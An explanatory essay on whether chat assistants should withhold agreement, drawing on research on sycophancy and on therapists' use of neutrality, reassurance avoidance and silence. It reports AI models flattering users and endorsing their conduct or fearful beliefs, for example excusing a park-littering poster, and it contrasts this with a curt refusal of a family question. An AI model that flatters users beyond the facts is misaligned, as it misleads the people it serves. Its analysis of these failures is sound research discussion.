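# When a chat assistant should hold back agreement instead of answering warmly

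## What it means to hold back affirmation

People bring chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini their quarrels, worries and decisions about other people, as well as homework and spreadsheets. In these personal conversations, an assistant holds back affirmation when it stays engaged with what the person has written but doesn't tell them that they are right. Psychotherapists do this routinely. They may restate what the client has said, murmur "mm-hm" or wait when a friend would agree or offer comfort. Chat assistants, by contrast, answer nearly every message, mostly at length and often with approval.

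Everyday words make it hard to discuss whether chat assistants should sometimes do as the therapist does, because "supportive" covers several things, and a response can do some of them without the others. Suppose a user writes, "I told my sister she is dead to me. I was right, wasn't I?" The user reports an act, asks for a verdict on it and signals which verdict they want. They don't say what the sister did or name a feeling, though one is easy to guess. An assistant could respond in at least eight ways.

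| Kind of reply | Example | What the user gets | What the user does not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | "Yes, you were right. You don't owe her anything." | The verdict they asked for, and an ally | Any doubt, or the sister's side |
| Validation alone | "A break with a sister is hard to carry. It makes sense that it's still on your mind." | Recognition that the feeling is understandable | A verdict on what they said to her |
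| Empathic reflection | "You've cut her off, and you're still asking yourself whether that was right." | A sign that someone has followed them, doubt included | A verdict, or anything new |
| Minimal encourager | "Mm-hm." | Attention and room to go on | A verdict, an interpretation, practical help |
| Open question | "What happened before you said it?" | Interest, and a direction to think in | A verdict, at least for now |
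| Disagreement | "That sounds like a painful point to reach. I don't think telling her that was right, though." | An honest verdict, kindly put | Approval |
| Refusal | "I can't comment on family matters." | A clear limit | Help with the quarrel |
| No reply | (nothing) | Time, if they know someone is still there | Everything else, including a sign that the message arrived |

### Approval and its neighbours

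Affirmation covers any reply that approves of the speaker, their view or their conduct. Clinical writing often ties it to validation, as in the chapter title *Affirmation/validation, self-disclosure, immediacy, and rupture repairs* (Farber, Hill and colleagues, 2023). The two need separating for the user with the sister, because a person can have good reason to be hurt and still have said something cruel.

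Endorsement means telling the speaker that their belief, judgement or action is right. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, give an example from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. GPT-4o cleared the poster and praised their intention to clean up. A human commenter answered that the lack of bins was deliberate, because parks expect visitors to take their rubbish home. Conversation analysts use a related term, affiliation, which *Safeguarding the Therapeutic Alliance* explains as showing that one is on the speaker's side. Affiliation is broader than endorsement because a listener can side with someone's feeling about an event as well as their judgement of it.

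Validation means telling someone that a feeling is understandable, without telling them that the belief or action behind it is right. *The who and what of validation* describes the clinical version, in which the therapist conveys that the client's responses make sense in the context of the client's life. *Defining pain-validation* notes that the psychologist Marsha Linehan likened validation to what Carl Rogers called unconditional positive regard, a caring acceptance that does not judge.

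Validation can be hard to separate from endorsement in practice, because the same sentence can do either, depending on what the person has already said. *Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services*, a study of counselling by text, classes "No one deserves to be treated like that" as unconditional positive regard, and puts praise in a separate class of evaluative language. The sentence offers acceptance to someone describing abuse. But if the assistant sent it to the user with the sister, it would be accepting an account the user has not yet given, and blaming the sister on that basis.

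Reassurance means telling a worried person that what they fear has not happened or will not happen, as in "Don't worry, she'll come round." The assistant cannot know that. Reassurance can also become endorsement when the fear rests on a false belief. *Position* (2026), an argument for building models around users' well-being, describes reports of people who told an assistant that they were frightened by what they were experiencing. The assistant kept affirming their interpretation of events when it could have offered a mundane explanation.

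An empathic reflection restates what the speaker seems to mean or feel, to show understanding. A minimal encourager is a very short reply, such as "mm-hm" or "I see", that shows attention and lets the speaker continue. Counsellors also call it a minimal response, and speech researchers call it a backchannel. Qi (2026), in *When Less Is More*, also counts short empathic remarks such as "that sounds difficult" as minimal encouragers, because they acknowledge the client without opening a new topic.

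Neither a noncommittal reply nor practical help is reliably neutral, because either can leave the user feeling approved of. A user who ends a question with "wasn't I?" may well read "mm-hm" as yes, and advice on how to tell the rest of the family about a break with a relative treats the break as settled. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this implicit affirmation in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. When they checked their labels against human annotators, explicit approval was easy to distinguish from explicit non-approval, but implicit approval was not easy to distinguish from neutrality, and they left both of the latter out of their main measure.

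Refusal means declining to help with what the user asked. An assistant that reflects back what the user said or asks a question hasn't refused, since it is still discussing the quarrel and can give a view later. But the user did ask for a view, and an assistant that only reflects for ten messages has in effect refused to give one. It may also be flattering the user by omission. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues borrow the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others, and count hedging and indirectness among the ways a model protects it too much. On their account, vagueness can spare the user's feelings as well as praise can.

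Deliberate non-response means choosing to say nothing when a reply is possible or expected. Abandonment means leaving a user who needs a response without one, or ending contact with no way to resume it. The two can look identical to the user. In face-to-face therapy, the client can see the therapist waiting, but even there researchers distinguish productive silence, in which the client feels, reflects or searches for words, from obstructive silence, in which the client withdraws or avoids.

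### Warm without agreeing

A reply's tone can vary independently of its verdict. In the table, the disagreeing reply is kinder than the refusal and arguably kinder than "mm-hm". *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a bad poem. A model can say that it sees the appeal and still point out serious flaws. It can also say flatly that it likes the poem, which defers to the user without warmth.

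They then tested the point on comments from the Reddit forum that had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A model rewrote the comments to acknowledge the poster's perspective while trying to keep the verdict, which stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. In an experiment with 200 participants, readers rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. Rewriting replies that models had written raised ratings by only 0.13 points, partly because those replies were already more considerate than the human ones. The readers, though, were bystanders rather than the people being judged.

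Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of a reply's verdict and its tone separately. In their experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct, in a friendly or a machine-like style. Approval made them surer that they had been in the right, while friendliness made no difference to that judgement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also separates verdict from tone, using identical tone instructions for its affirming, neutral and challenging assistants.

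An assistant can also fail in the opposite way, by holding to the facts and ignoring the person. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) call this the paternalism trap in *FIGS*, a test built from simulated conversations. In their example, a team lead suspects a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. A model may rightly answer that a missed deadline does not prove intent, but never mention that the lead is plainly frustrated. *FIGS* therefore scores unwarranted agreement and acknowledgement of feelings on separate scales. To score acknowledgement, its grader checks whether the response still addresses this particular person once the warm words are removed.

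People want approval only up to a point. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, collected about a thousand usable questionnaires on replies to work and personal conflicts. The replies ranged from critical through neutral and mildly supportive to effusive. Trust and perceived competence rose as the replies became more approving, then fell. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants trusted the approving assistant more than the disapproving one. The results are compatible, since comparing two assistants cannot reveal a peak between them.

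Models do not keep their tone separate from their verdict without help. Isley and colleagues gave models two versions of each quarrel, the poster's own account and a neutral third-person one, and scored how much more leniently the models judged the poster when they read the poster's account. A score of 0.5 means that the version made no difference. An instruction to be more receptive shifted verdicts towards the poster, raising the score from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models wrote their judgement first and reworded it afterwards, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50.

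### One message in, one reply out

A typed chat runs in strict turns. The user sends a message, and the program passes it to a language model along with the conversation so far and any standing instructions from the developer. The model generates a reply one fragment at a time until it produces a marker that ends the reply. In a basic chat, nothing more happens until the user writes again.

A chat assistant can't easily copy the therapist's repertoire. A therapist can murmur "mm-hm" while the client is talking without interrupting. In a chat, "mm-hm" arrives after the user has finished, uses up the assistant's whole turn, and leaves the user to start again. Human counsellors seem to adjust when they work by text. In the data that Qi analysed, minimal responses made up about 21% of counsellors' utterances in English transcripts of face-to-face sessions, but only 4 to 5% in Chinese and Japanese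 text counselling, though these sessions also differed in language and setting. Silence is even harder to copy, because an ordinary chat program is built to display some text each turn. A full-duplex model, which is a speech model that can listen and speak at the same time, has no fixed turns, so it must decide at every moment whether to talk.

### Where the agreeable reply comes from

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it to imitate good replies to example messages. If those replies offer sympathy and approval to people in quarrels, the model learns to do the same. In preference training, the next stage, graders or users compare replies, such as "Yes, you were right" and "What happened before you said it?", and further training makes replies like the preferred one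 more likely.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or excuse the user beyond what the facts support. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a clear example in which a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model is sycophantic if it can work out the correct answer but agrees with the user anyway. Calling the user brilliant is a different kind of sycophancy, whatever answer the model gives.

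The sister message has no known correct answer to check a reply against. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test for sycophancy that requires three conditions. The user gives a cue about what they believe or want to hear, the reply moves towards it, and the move reduces accuracy, scrutiny or warranted doubt. Neither warmth alone nor sincere agreement counts. "Wasn't I?" is a cue, and "Yes, you were right" moves towards it. The reply meets the third condition because the assistant has judged a quarrel it knows only one sentence about. If the user had described years of threats from the sister, the same "yes" might be acceptable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, use a similar standard. They sort replies into seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and count agreement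 as a fault only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training causes sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training, can amplify it. If graders tend to prefer replies that share the user's premise, the training signal comes to include the rule of thumb that "agreement is good", and harder optimisation then strengthens it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage. On a test of personal advice, it stood at 41 to 53% after pre-training and at 75 to 84% after supervised fine-tuning. Across three tests, preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models are small, with three to eight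 billion parameters, and commercial ones may differ.

Graders also favor agreeable replies less strongly than is usually claimed. In three collections of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the cases closest to the sister message, the margin reached 23.4 points among visitors voting on a public website but was slightly negative among annotators whom another project had recruited across five countries to capture diverse values. Graders' preferences could therefore plausibly amplify the habit of agreeing, but the effect depends on who does the grading, and in the models that Yang and colleagues measured, most of the habit was present before training on any grader's preferences.

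### When it helps, and whether a model can tell

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study of online discussions about ChatGPT, reports users' concern that constant validation lets people feel justified in cutting others off. About a tenth of the discussions were positive about sycophantic behaviour, and some users defended it as a legitimate therapeutic technique. Both groups could be right about different people. The user with the sister may have spoken in a temper and want permission to undo it, or may have escaped someone dangerous and be wavering. Asking "What happened before you said it?" helps in the first case, but in the second it might sound like one more demand to justify leaving.

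This raises the questions of when holding back helps the person and whether a model can recognise those moments. Evidence on the first question comes from experiments and from process research, the study of what therapist and client do moment by moment in sessions and how it relates to outcome. None of this evidence settles the second question, because a technique that works for a trained listener may do harm in a system that applies it at the wrong moment. Qi found that strong commercial models could produce a minimal response when told to, but did not reliably recognise when one was appropriate.

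## Why clinicians sometimes say less

Psychotherapists of several schools hold back approval, but for different reasons. One stays neutral because praise would be a judgement, another because the client has already asked the same question ten times that day. The reason matters for chat assistants too, because it determines when they should stop holding back.

### Praise as a judgement

The American psychologist Carl Rogers, who developed client-centred therapy from the 1940s on, believed that people suffer when their sense of worth depends on meeting other people's conditions. Praise adds to those conditions because it implies that the person giving it is also entitled to judge you unfavourably. Rogers also held that people who feel accepted whatever they report will look at themselves more honestly and begin to trust their own judgement. A therapist should therefore accept clients without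 judging them, even favourably.

A 1965 film shows Carl Rogers in a half-hour session with a client called Gloria. Brodley and Lietaer's *Transcripts of Carl Rogers' Therapy Sessions* reproduces the session and the talk he gave beforehand, in which he predicted that a client who feels prized will come to prize herself and rely less on outside evaluation. Gloria was newly divorced. Her nine-year-old daughter had asked whether she had slept with a man since leaving the girl's father, and Gloria had lied. She wanted Rogers to tell her whether the truth would harm the child. He said he wished he could give her the answer, and went on reflecting what she felt. She complained, laughing, that he was going to let her "stew in it". He said he didn't want that, but the matter was too private for him to answer for her. Later he asked what she wished he would say, and she said she wanted him to tell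 her to be honest and take the risk that her daughter would accept her.

So Gloria had an answer of her own, as Rogers's theory predicts, though she said she felt hopeless before she reached it. She may also have wanted permission from the start. One session isn't enough to tell which reading is right.

Rogers wasn't always neutral, either. He suggested to Gloria that she wasn't being fully honest with herself. Macmillan's textbook chapter *54.3 Humanistic Therapies* notes that he conceded no therapist can be totally nondirective. In another session, which the chapter excerpts, Rogers waited twenty seconds while a client wept. When the client then claimed not to care, he stayed close to them but declined to agree, answering that some part of them did care, because some part was weeping.

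According to Dewey's online psychology textbook, Rogers noted that people who entered therapy expecting practical advice were likely to be disillusioned. Many users of a chat assistant expect the same kind of advice.

### A wish left unsatisfied

Psychoanalysts also withhold agreement, but for a less gentle reason. In a 1915 paper on patients who fall in love with their analysts, Sigmund Freud wrote that treatment must proceed in abstinence. He assumed that patients bring to the analyst wishes they formed towards earlier figures, such as a wish for a parent's approval. In his view, satisfying such a wish makes it fade from notice, so the analyst leaves it unsatisfied to let them both examine where it comes from. When a patient asks "I was right, wasn't I?", the analyst therefore doesn't say yes, and may ask what hearing it would mean to the patient.

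If Freud was right, withholding approval should bring out stronger feelings about the analyst, including annoyance, and then memories of other people whose approval the patient wanted. Giving approval should end the discussion. But patients also get annoyed with analysts who are merely cold, and the theory alone offers no way to distinguish the two kinds of annoyance. Freud also limited how much analysts should withhold, since he thought perhaps no sick person could tolerate being deprived of everything they desired. Heinz Kohut, a later analyst, argued that some patients had never had enough admiration as children, and that a reserved analyst could repeat that early harm.

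Abstinence also depends on a continuing relationship in which someone helps the patient examine the wish that the clinician declined to satisfy. A user who closes the chat window after an evasive reply has been refused what they wanted without getting that help.

### Answering one part of a remark

Two later therapies drop the general reserve and ask the therapist to respond to some things a client says and not to others.

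William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, first for people with drinking problems. Someone thinking about change already sees arguments for and against it. If the counsellor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it, and people grow more committed to whatever they hear themselves argue. The counsellor therefore tries to get the client to make the case for change. If a client says, "I know I should cut down, but it's the only thing that relaxes me," the counsellor explores the first half and responds more lightly to the second. Affirmation is one of the method's basic skills, but counsellors direct it at a strength or effort the client has shown. The theory is that selective responses increase the client's talk in favour of change, and that this talk predicts what the client later does.

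The method is suitable only when there is good reason to favour one direction. For choices a counsellor shouldn't steer, such as whether to have a child, Miller and Rollnick recommend giving both sides equal attention. Whether to break with a sister seems to be such a choice, though that may change once the user explains what happened.

Marsha Linehan designed dialectical behaviour therapy for people with overwhelming emotions, many of them suicidal. She held that many of these people grew up around others who dismissed their feelings. Telling them that a real feeling is unfounded raises their distress, but approving of a mistaken belief or a damaging act leaves it in place, so the therapist should validate only what is valid. If a client says, "You were five minutes late, so you hate me," the therapist can acknowledge that the hurt makes sense in someone whom people have often let down,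 but shouldn't pretend that the conclusion follows.

Linehan's theory predicts that accurate validation will calm a client enough to hear a challenge. It also predicts that validating everything will soothe clients without changing anything, and that challenge alone will drive them away. But her therapists also give explicit encouragement, which she called cheerleading, and tell discouraged clients that they are doing their best and can manage. Rogers's argument against praise is weak here, because a noncommittal "mm-hm" can sound like contempt to a client who expects it.

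### Reassurance and the missed surprise

Exposure therapists have the most specific reason for saying less. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have frightening, unwanted thoughts and perform rituals to relieve the fear. In exposure and response prevention, the standard psychological treatment, they face whatever sets off the fear without performing the ritual. *Inhibitory learning approaches to exposure therapy* (Jacoby and Abramowitz, 2016) describes a driver who fears she has hit a pedestrian without noticing. She practises driving through crowded streets without checking the roadside or the local news afterwards. Asking her husband whether she could have hit someone would be another way of checking, and an answer of "Of course you didn't" would complete the ritual.

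His answer is very probably true, so it isn't obvious why it should do harm. The usual explanation is inhibitory learning, which Jacoby and Abramowitz illustrate with a patient who fears catching herpes from doorknobs in public toilets:

1. The patient has come to associate doorknobs with herpes, so that touching one brings fear and an urge to escape.
2. Before an exposure, the patient states what they expect to happen. They then touch the doorknob and skip the ritual.
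3. The expected harm doesn't occur, or the fear turns out to be more manageable than the patient predicted. This mismatch creates a second association, between doorknobs and nothing happening.
4. The first association survives, and from then on the two compete whenever the patient meets a doorknob.
5. The old association can win again after time has passed, in a new place or after an unexpected fright. The patient may have learned only that doorknobs are safe "on Mondays at 4 PM, in this particular bathroom".

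Reassurance interferes at the third step. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's learning model of 1972, on which exposure theorists draw, expresses the idea in an equation:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here ΔV is the change in how strongly a cue predicts harm, and α and β set the speed of learning. λ stands for what actually happened, which is zero if no harm came, and ΣV is the total expectation from all the cues present. Suppose that a doorknob predicts harm with a strength of 0.8 and that αβ is 0.5. One harmless touch changes the prediction by 0.5 × (0 − 0.8), or −0.4. Now suppose that a partner says, "I've just disinfected it," and that this counts as a cue for safety with a strength of −0.6. The total expectation falls to 0.2, and the same harmless touch changes the prediction by only −0.1. The numbers are invented, but they show how a true and kind remark could use up the surprise. (The equation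 treats the old fear as simply shrinking, so it captures the role of surprise but not the survival of the first association.)

Craske, Treanor and colleagues (2014), in *Maximizing exposure therapy*, use the term safety signals for cues that lower a patient's expectation of harm. They describe Roberto, a father with intrusive images of suffocating his newborn son, who often asked his wife to tell him what a good father he was. In one exercise, he rested his hand on the sleeping baby's neck for ten minutes. He did this alone because his wife's presence lowered his expectation of doing harm. Beforehand, he put the chance that he would try to suffocate the baby at 80%. Afterwards, he wrote that he could be alone with his son and not hurt him.

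Roberto's therapist talked about the danger at length, but only after the exercise. Craske and colleagues now save such discussion for afterwards, when it helps the patient remember what happened. Telling someone before they approach a dog that it is unlikely to bite reduces the mismatch they are supposed to learn from, between what they expect and what happens. This advice about timing follows from the theory, but Jacoby and Abramowitz found no study that had tested it.

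### How good the evidence is

The evidence that exposure and response prevention works is stronger than the evidence for the explanation of why it works. In the trials that Jacoby and Abramowitz review, the treatment outperforms credible alternatives such as relaxation training. However, 14 to 31% of patients do not respond, and up to 50 to 60% of those who do later relapse at least partly.

Studies of safety signals conflict. Craske and colleagues cite early work in which safety behaviours made exposure less effective, but also a study of people with contamination fears in which using hygienic wipes after each exposure did not increase the return of fear. Other researchers did not find the expected harm in people afraid of enclosed spaces. Craske and colleagues still recommend removing safety signals, immediately if the patient is willing, or gradually if that would keep the patient in treatment.

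Evidence that surprise drives the improvement is also thin. In one experiment, people who feared their own bodily sensations continued exposure until they rated their predicted catastrophe as 5% likely or less. They improved more than comparison groups, but as Jacoby and Abramowitz point out, they also had about three times as many exposure trials. *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning* (Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann, 2023) still described causal evidence as elusive. *Exposure therapy tailored to inhibitory learning principles in a naturalistic setting* (Kühne, Hobrecker and colleagues, 2024) reports large improvements in 21 OCD outpatients, but the study had no comparison group to show what the inhibitory-learning element contributed.

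The largest of these studies, *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Elsner, Jacobi and colleagues, 2022), followed 110 patients through 20 sessions of therapy and supports two explanations. Patients whose distress fell further during the first exposure had a larger percentage reduction in symptoms, which fits the older theory that fear fades through habituation. Patients were also more likely to reach remission when the distress they felt differed from what they had expected. Habituation would be a separate reason to withhold reassurance, because a patient who is calmed immediately doesn't stay with the fear long enough for it to fade by itself.

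Elsner and colleagues chose not to measure whether the feared event happened. Many patients already know that it is unlikely, and going home to see whether the house is on fire looks much like a compulsion. Other fears, such as damnation or getting cancer in ten years, can't be tested in a session. Jacoby and Abramowitz would have the patient test a more immediate prediction, that the uncertainty itself will be unbearable, for example by standing in the pesticide aisle of a garden shop while thinking about cancer. The patient learns that they can live with not knowing, since nothing in the shop could show that the fear was false.

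Sometimes it is better for a clinician to say more. *Extinction and beyond* (Berg, Webler and colleagues, 2024) describes a treatment for patients who believe that blasphemous thoughts will send them to hell. About five minutes into an imagined scene of damnation, when the patient is very afraid, the therapist suggests that the thoughts might show how much the patient loves God. The therapist compares them to the sudden image of falling that makes people step back from a cliff. The therapist doesn't promise that the patient is safe from hell, but does give them substantial new information, which they have to restate in their own words.

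### Therapeutic friction

Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, extend the argument from relatives to chat assistants. They call the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that this kind of learning requires "therapeutic friction", and they locate it in the patient's surroundings. This distinguishes it from resisting a ritual, which is an action the patient takes, and from tolerating doubt, which is an ability the patient has. Friction determines whether the patient ever needs that ability. Someone who tolerates doubt well and has well-planned exposures can still fail to learn if every question is answered immediately.

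Five properties of an answer determine how much friction remains. The examples here continue the case of the doorknob.

| Property | Friction remains | Friction goes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The partner is at work until six | A reply arrives within seconds |
| Certainty | "I doubt it, but I can't be sure" | "No, that's impossible" |
| Fit | A leaflet on how herpes spreads | A reply about this doorknob and this cut on the thumb |
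| Cost | Embarrassment, or a partner's sigh | Next to nothing |
| Repeatability | The partner declines to answer a third time | The patient rephrases until the answer feels right |

A typical chat assistant falls in the right-hand column for speed, fit, cost and repeatability. Assistants vary more in certainty, and Zaboski and colleagues accept that one that hedges should do less damage.

They also describe the opposite failure, in which the assistant agrees with the user's fear. When asked whether someone could have caught HIV from a door handle, a sycophantic model may list remote possibilities in an even-handed tone, which confirms the expectation that treatment is meant to change. Training a model to agree less might correct this but leave the first problem, reassurance, in place, because "No, that's impossible" both contradicts and reassures the user.

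Zaboski and colleagues write that clinicians have to judge how much friction a patient needs, because friction isn't therapeutic in itself and an environment that never answers is not optimal. A person who answered instantly, with certainty and without limit would do the same harm as a machine that did so. To tell useful help from reassurance, they suggest asking how the patient knew when to stop. A patient drafting a list of exposures stops when the list is finished, whereas a patient seeking reassurance stops when they feel a certain way, which may not last.

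No study has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI system weakens inhibitory learning. Zaboski and colleagues base their argument on the similarity between a chat assistant and a relative who goes along with a patient's rituals. They note that symptoms often worsen when relatives do this, though the link could partly arise because people with worse symptoms probably ask their relatives to go along more. They make six predictions and propose tests that could refute them. In one test, patients would predict the outcome of an exposure, receive either a validating or a noncommittal reply, and then find out what happened. If expectations changed equally in both groups, the claim that sycophantic replies block learning would fail. Another test would vary how hedged, tailored, fast and repeatable the answers are while keeping the source the same.

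### Support without reassurance

Therapists who tell families to stop answering can leave the patient with nothing. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, liken this to turning off the water on someone who washes compulsively. They propose helping patients shift from seeking reassurance to seeking support. People seeking reassurance want information from someone who seems to have it, so they can feel more certain they are safe from harm, while people seeking support want encouragement or help coping with distress. The driver's husband could say, "This doubt is horrible, and I'll sit with you while it's bad," which supports her without telling her whether she hit anyone.

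Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness, for about 90 minutes each. Eight in each group sought reassurance every day. All ten people with OCD said reassurance usually made them feel better, compared with half of those with health anxiety, and both groups consistently said the relief was short-lived. One participant described the fear coming back as like being "grabbed in the guts again". The people with OCD also paid close attention to how the answer was given, including whether the other person looked confident. Seven of them wanted to shed responsibility for the harm they feared, and one arranged for someone else to look at the taps last.

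Every participant typically became more fearful when others withheld reassurance. Those with OCD also described anger and frustration, and one felt "completely abandoned". Most then kept asking or found someone else to ask. Refusing may therefore only lead the person to ask someone else, and it leaves them feeling punished. Giving in has a drawback too. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* (Haciomeroglu, 2020) reports that, among 53 people with OCD who filled in questionnaires, those who sought the same reassurance more often also reported more guilt, though that correlation doesn't establish which came first.

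The participants with OCD who sought support found it helpful. They asked for it less often, mostly when they felt low or hopeless, and said people gave it gladly. But seven of the ten with health anxiety could not recall seeking support for their anxiety, and five of those seven saw no difference between support and reassurance. They might well hear a supportive reply as a failure to answer. The interviews covered only twenty people, all white and recruited in Britain, and did not test whether replacing reassurance with support helps anyone recover.

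### One question, five therapists

If Gloria had asked all five kinds of therapist whether the truth would hurt her daughter, Rogers and an analyst would both have declined to answer, but they would have responded differently to her complaint about being left to stew. Rogers hurried to say he didn't want that, because in his theory a client has to feel accepted before she can explore. An analyst might have let the complaint stand and asked who else had left her to stew. If the frustration continued, Rogers would expect her to become more guarded, while the analyst would expect her to reveal more.

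A motivational interviewer might have noticed that Gloria had already called honesty the most important thing to her, and invited her to say more about it. Rogers would have considered that steering. A therapist trained by Linehan would probably have been the most willing to give an opinion. The therapist could call Gloria's guilt about lying valid because it fits her own standards, but her fear that the girl would think her "a devil" is a prediction that may be wrong.

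An exposure therapist would want to know how often she had asked. If this was the first time, she was asking for information, and the therapist could tell her frankly what a nine-year-old is likely to understand. If she had already asked two friends and her doctor that week, and felt better for an hour each time, another answer would probably feed the worry. Her question could be worded the same way in both cases, so the right reply depends on a history that a single message does not contain.

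## What recorded sessions show about silence

Researchers can use recordings of therapy to check some of the predictions that clinical theories make about saying less. Silence is the easiest form of holding back to study, because anyone with a recording can time it, but it is harder to say whose silence it is. Most of the measured pauses belong to the client, who stops to think, feel or find a word while the therapist waits. The recordings offer much less evidence about a different kind of silence, in which a therapist hears "I was right, wasn't I?" and says nothing.

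### Sorting the pauses

In ordinary conversation, people usually reply within 100 to 300 milliseconds and seldom stay silent for much more than a second. Therapy is slower, and Fenner (2024) explains in *Silence after narratives by patients in psychodynamic psychotherapy* that researchers usually count a pause as silence only if it lasts at least three seconds, since a shorter one may just be a stumble. This conventional threshold makes studies easier to compare but excludes two-second hesitations that might matter.

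Most studies that relate silence to outcome use the Pausing Inventory Categorization System, a manual by the psychologist Heidi Levitt that lets coders classify pauses in a transcript without asking the client. *How Speakers Orient to the Notable Absence of Talk* (Knol, Koole and colleagues, 2020) describes how Levitt developed it. An interviewer played clients parts of their latest session that contained pauses of at least three seconds and asked what they had experienced during the pauses. Levitt built the system from their answers. In the table, an invented client pauses after telling her therapist that she said her sister was dead to her.

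| Group | Kind of pause | What the client is doing | What she might say next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | Emotional | Feeling something strongly | "I didn't think I'd miss her." |
| Productive | Expressive | Looking for the right words | "Erased. That's how she made me feel." |
| Productive | Reflective | Making a connection or questioning herself | "I did the same thing to my father." |
| Neutral | Mnemonic | Trying to remember | "It was the Sunday, after lunch." |
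| Neutral | Associational | Drifting to another topic | "I still have her car keys, actually." |
| Obstructive | Disengaged | Backing away from the subject | "I don't know. It's fine." |
| Obstructive | Interactional | Thinking about the therapist or the question | "Sorry, what did you want me to say?" |

Coders rely on the words around the pause. In *Assessing silent processes in psychotherapy*, Frankel, Levitt and colleagues (2006) report that coders agree well with one another and with clients' own descriptions, so the categories are probably more than guesswork.

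If coders classify a pause as productive largely because the client says something perceptive when it ends, a link between productive pauses and recovery may partly mean that clients who say perceptive things recover, whether or not they pause first. Coders also know what was said after the silence, which a therapist deciding whether to wait cannot know.

### Good and poor outcomes

In a study of Rogers's client-centred therapy for depression, Frankel and colleagues compared the three clients with the best outcomes and the three with the poorest. Coders classified 1,503 silences from 90 sessions, about 17 per session. The client-therapist pairs with good outcomes had more emotional, expressive and highly reflective silences, and fewer disengaged and interactional ones.

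There were many silences, but they came from only six clients, so one slow, thoughtful talker among the three successful ones could have shifted the totals considerably. Choosing clients from the extremes also makes the difference look bigger than it would be among clients in general.

*Mind the gap*, a larger 2018 study by Daniel, Folke and colleagues, without Levitt, found a similar pattern. It covers 69 women and one man with bulimia, randomly assigned to two years of psychoanalytic therapy or 20 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Coders found 6,236 pauses in 175 sessions, about 36 per session, and more in the psychoanalytic treatment. Among clients with good outcomes, a higher share of pauses were productive, especially in the middle of treatment, and a lower share were obstructive, especially towards the end. Because these are shares, pausing often would not by itself improve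 a client's figures.

The timing leaves open whether obstructive silence caused the lack of progress or resulted from it. A client who is still bingeing near the end of treatment may have lost faith in the therapy and have little to say about it.

In *A study of silent disengagement and distressing emotion in psychotherapy*, Stringer, Levitt and colleagues (2010) focused on silences in which clients withdrew or resisted. They coded 52 sessions and compared the silences with questionnaires that clients completed around the same time and later. Disengaged silence predicted worse scores on a short depression scale at both points. It predicted worse scores on a five-item symptom checklist only in the short term, and it did not significantly predict scores on the Outcome Questionnaire-45, a general measure of how a client is doing.

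Stringer and colleagues looked at individual items on the depression scale and found that disengagement was followed by lower mood and harsher self-judgement in the short term, but only the harsher self-judgement lasted. One explanation is that clients who fall silent in shame and get no help go home feeling worse about themselves. Another is that people who already think badly of themselves withdraw more in sessions and still think badly of themselves afterwards. They found no effect on the general measure, which is a reason to be cautious about calling these silences harmful overall.

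### Do better clients simply pause more?

In *Mind the gap*, clients who paused more frequently had, on average, a weaker alliance, meaning a poorer working relationship with the therapist. They were also more likely to have an insecure attachment style, a lasting difficulty in trusting or depending on people close to them, which the researchers assessed in a long interview. These findings count against the simple version of the objection that silence only looks useful because clients who would have recovered anyway pause more.

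A subtler explanation is still possible. Someone who finds it easy to think aloud in front of another person may, because of that ease, pause in useful ways, get on well with the therapist and recover. Obstructive pauses were also relatively more common among insecurely attached clients, which fits this explanation. If it is right, useful pauses are a sign of the client's ease, and a therapist who left longer gaps for a distrustful client might achieve nothing.

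More pausing can also be an early sign of trouble. *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy* (2023) is about ruptures, the moments when the working relationship breaks down and the patient either confronts the therapist or withdraws. Pauses were more common during withdrawal and began to increase before it started. They were most common when the patient was giving minimal responses. A patient's "yeah" or "fine" can therefore be a sign of withdrawal, even though a therapist's "mm-hm" is meant to show attention.

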